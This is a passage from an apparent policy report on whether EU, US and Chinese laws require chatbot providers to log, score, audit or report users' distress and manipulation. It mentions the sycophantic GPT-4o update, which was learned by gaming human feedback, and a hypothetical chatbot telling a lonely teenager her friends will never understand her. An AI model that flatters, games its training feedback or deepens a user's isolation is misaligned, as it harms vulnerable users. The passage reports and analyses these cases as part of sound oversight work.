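Article 5 of the AI Act applies to every AI system, including ordinary chatbots. It prohibits techniques that work below a person's awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, if they meet three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

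The ban on purposefully manipulative techniques could cover the flattery in the GPT-4o update, even though it was a side effect of training. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance by gaming the human feedback used to train it. The ban's other conditions would be harder to prove because, like Gausen's definition of influence, the ban depends on what a person would otherwise have done, which can't be determined from a chat log.

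The ban doesn't require companies to keep logs. A company that scored its chatbot's replies for influence could be creating evidence against itself, and would have less to hand over if it didn't score them. The threat of a fine may still persuade companies to test their models before release, when they can fix problems before these lead to a legal case, but it gives them much less reason to keep influence scores on real conversations.

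### What the new audit laws cover

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. It appears to be one of the state laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over AI. Auditors under such laws check whether a developer follows its published safety plan. The audit would cover users' distress and the chatbot's influence on them only if the plan did, so a developer could pass without anyone sampling chats for missed crises.

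California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of people and firms that audit AI systems. A regulator could use it to find a qualified auditor or exclude one with a record of misconduct. The registry doesn't require any company to have its distress monitor audited, and it doesn't give auditors access to logs. It would have been more useful alongside the independent audits that legislators left out of SB 243.

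### When a distress score becomes health data

Privacy law limits this record-keeping. The data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. The storage limitation principle requires companies to delete or anonymise the data once they no longer need it for that purpose. The invented log row at the start of this report used a pseudonym, u-7f3a91, but the row remains personal data as long as the company can link it to an account.

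A distress score is also likely to count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information can fall into a protected category even if it reveals something sensitive only by inference. A score of 0.91 for suicidal thoughts is an inference about a person's mental health, whether or not it is correct.

The GDPR bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, and the obvious exceptions are poorly suited to distress monitoring. A company can ask for explicit consent, but people who refuse would go unmonitored. It can process the data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most chatbot users are capable. It can also rely on a law that requires the monitoring for reasons of substantial public interest, but the AI Act puts no such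 duty on general chatbots. A company that monitors distress voluntarily may therefore have a weaker legal basis than one required to do so.

The rules in the United States are patchier. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it usually doesn't apply to consumer chatbots. Washington State's My Health My Data Act does cover health information that a company infers from other data. It requires consent unless the company needs the data to provide a service the consumer asked for. It is debatable whether distress monitoring is part of the service a chatbot user asks for.

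In *China issues rules to address emotional dependency on AI companion bots*, Lin and Zhang (2026) report that China requires providers to encrypt data and let users copy or delete their chat histories. Providers may not share interaction data without consent unless the law requires it. If users deleted chats about a crisis, inspectors and auditors would have the same gaps in their records.

Minimisation still allows auditing. Even the sample of 16,800 in the earlier example was less than 2% of the unflagged conversations. A company could keep the text of such a sample for a few months under tight access rules and delete the rest on the normal schedule. It would have to define the purpose in advance and tell users about it. Keeping every conversation for years in case somebody wants to study it would be much harder to defend.

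### Twenty million conversations for a copyright case

The largest known order to preserve ChatGPT conversations came from copyright litigation, not from concerns about safety. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted chat logs to check whether ChatGPT had reproduced their work.

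| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete |
| 26 June 2025 | District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection |
| 26 September 2025 | The duty to preserve new logs ended, though OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified conversations |
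| 2 December 2025 | Wang declined to reconsider |
| 5 January 2026 | Stein upheld the order to produce them |

The preservation order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. For over four months, OpenAI had to keep these conversations, including any about users' health or marriages. The order did not apply to business customers on the Enterprise plan or to developers whose contracts provided for no data retention.

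The publishers originally asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to the case. The judges decided that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the logs gave users enough privacy.

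The orders show that a court can require a company to give outsiders complete conversations in bulk. But the publishers obtained the logs as evidence for a lawsuit already under way, which doesn't establish that safety researchers could get them. The sample would also be of limited use for studying recent harms because it runs from December 2022 to November 2024, ending before the flattering GPT-4o update and Brooks's three weeks of delusions. Researchers also couldn't ask users how they had fared, because the identifying details have been removed.

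The sample almost certainly still contains some very private material. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages touched on suicide. If the same share of conversations did, the sample would include about 10,000 of them. Experts working on a copyright dispute could come across these conversations, but no law gives the same access to auditors checking how a company monitors users' distress.

### One girl, three weeks

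Suppose a 16-year-old uses a chatbot every night. In the first week, she talks to it for two hours and twenty minutes at a stretch. In the second week, she writes that nobody else understands her, and the chatbot replies that her friends probably never will. In the third week, she says she doesn't want to be alive, and the chatbot gives her a helpline number. She isn't physically harmed and doesn't break any usage policy.

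| Regime | Detect | Store | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, if the service is within the rules | Her age, signs of dependence, extreme distress and danger to life | Network logs, and a guardian's contact details | To her guardian if her life is clearly in danger; to the regulator, how the service handles such cases in general |
| California, if the service is a companion chatbot | The message in week three | At least a count of referrals | One more referral in the annual total; to her parents, if the case meets the test in Adam's Law |
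| EU, as a general chatbot | Nothing specific to her distress | No required chat log | Nothing, unless serious harm follows and the provider links it to its model |
| EU, as a high-risk medical device | Events relevant to the product's risks | Event logs for at least six months | Nothing, because no serious incident has occurred |
| Illinois | Nothing in her conversation, unless the developer's safety plan covers it | No chat log for this purpose | Nothing about her |

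She would see a reminder about the time in the first week under China's rules but not under California's, because each session ends 40 minutes short of California's three-hour limit. If she were 35, California's rule on break reminders wouldn't apply, but the referral in week three would still count in the same way.

None of these laws would clearly require the company to report the chatbot's remark about her friends. In China, the remark could be part of a violation if it made her more dependent and damaged her friendships, but the provider does not have to count such replies. A California operator would report that the chatbot gave her a helpline number in the third week, but would not have to record what it told her in the second.
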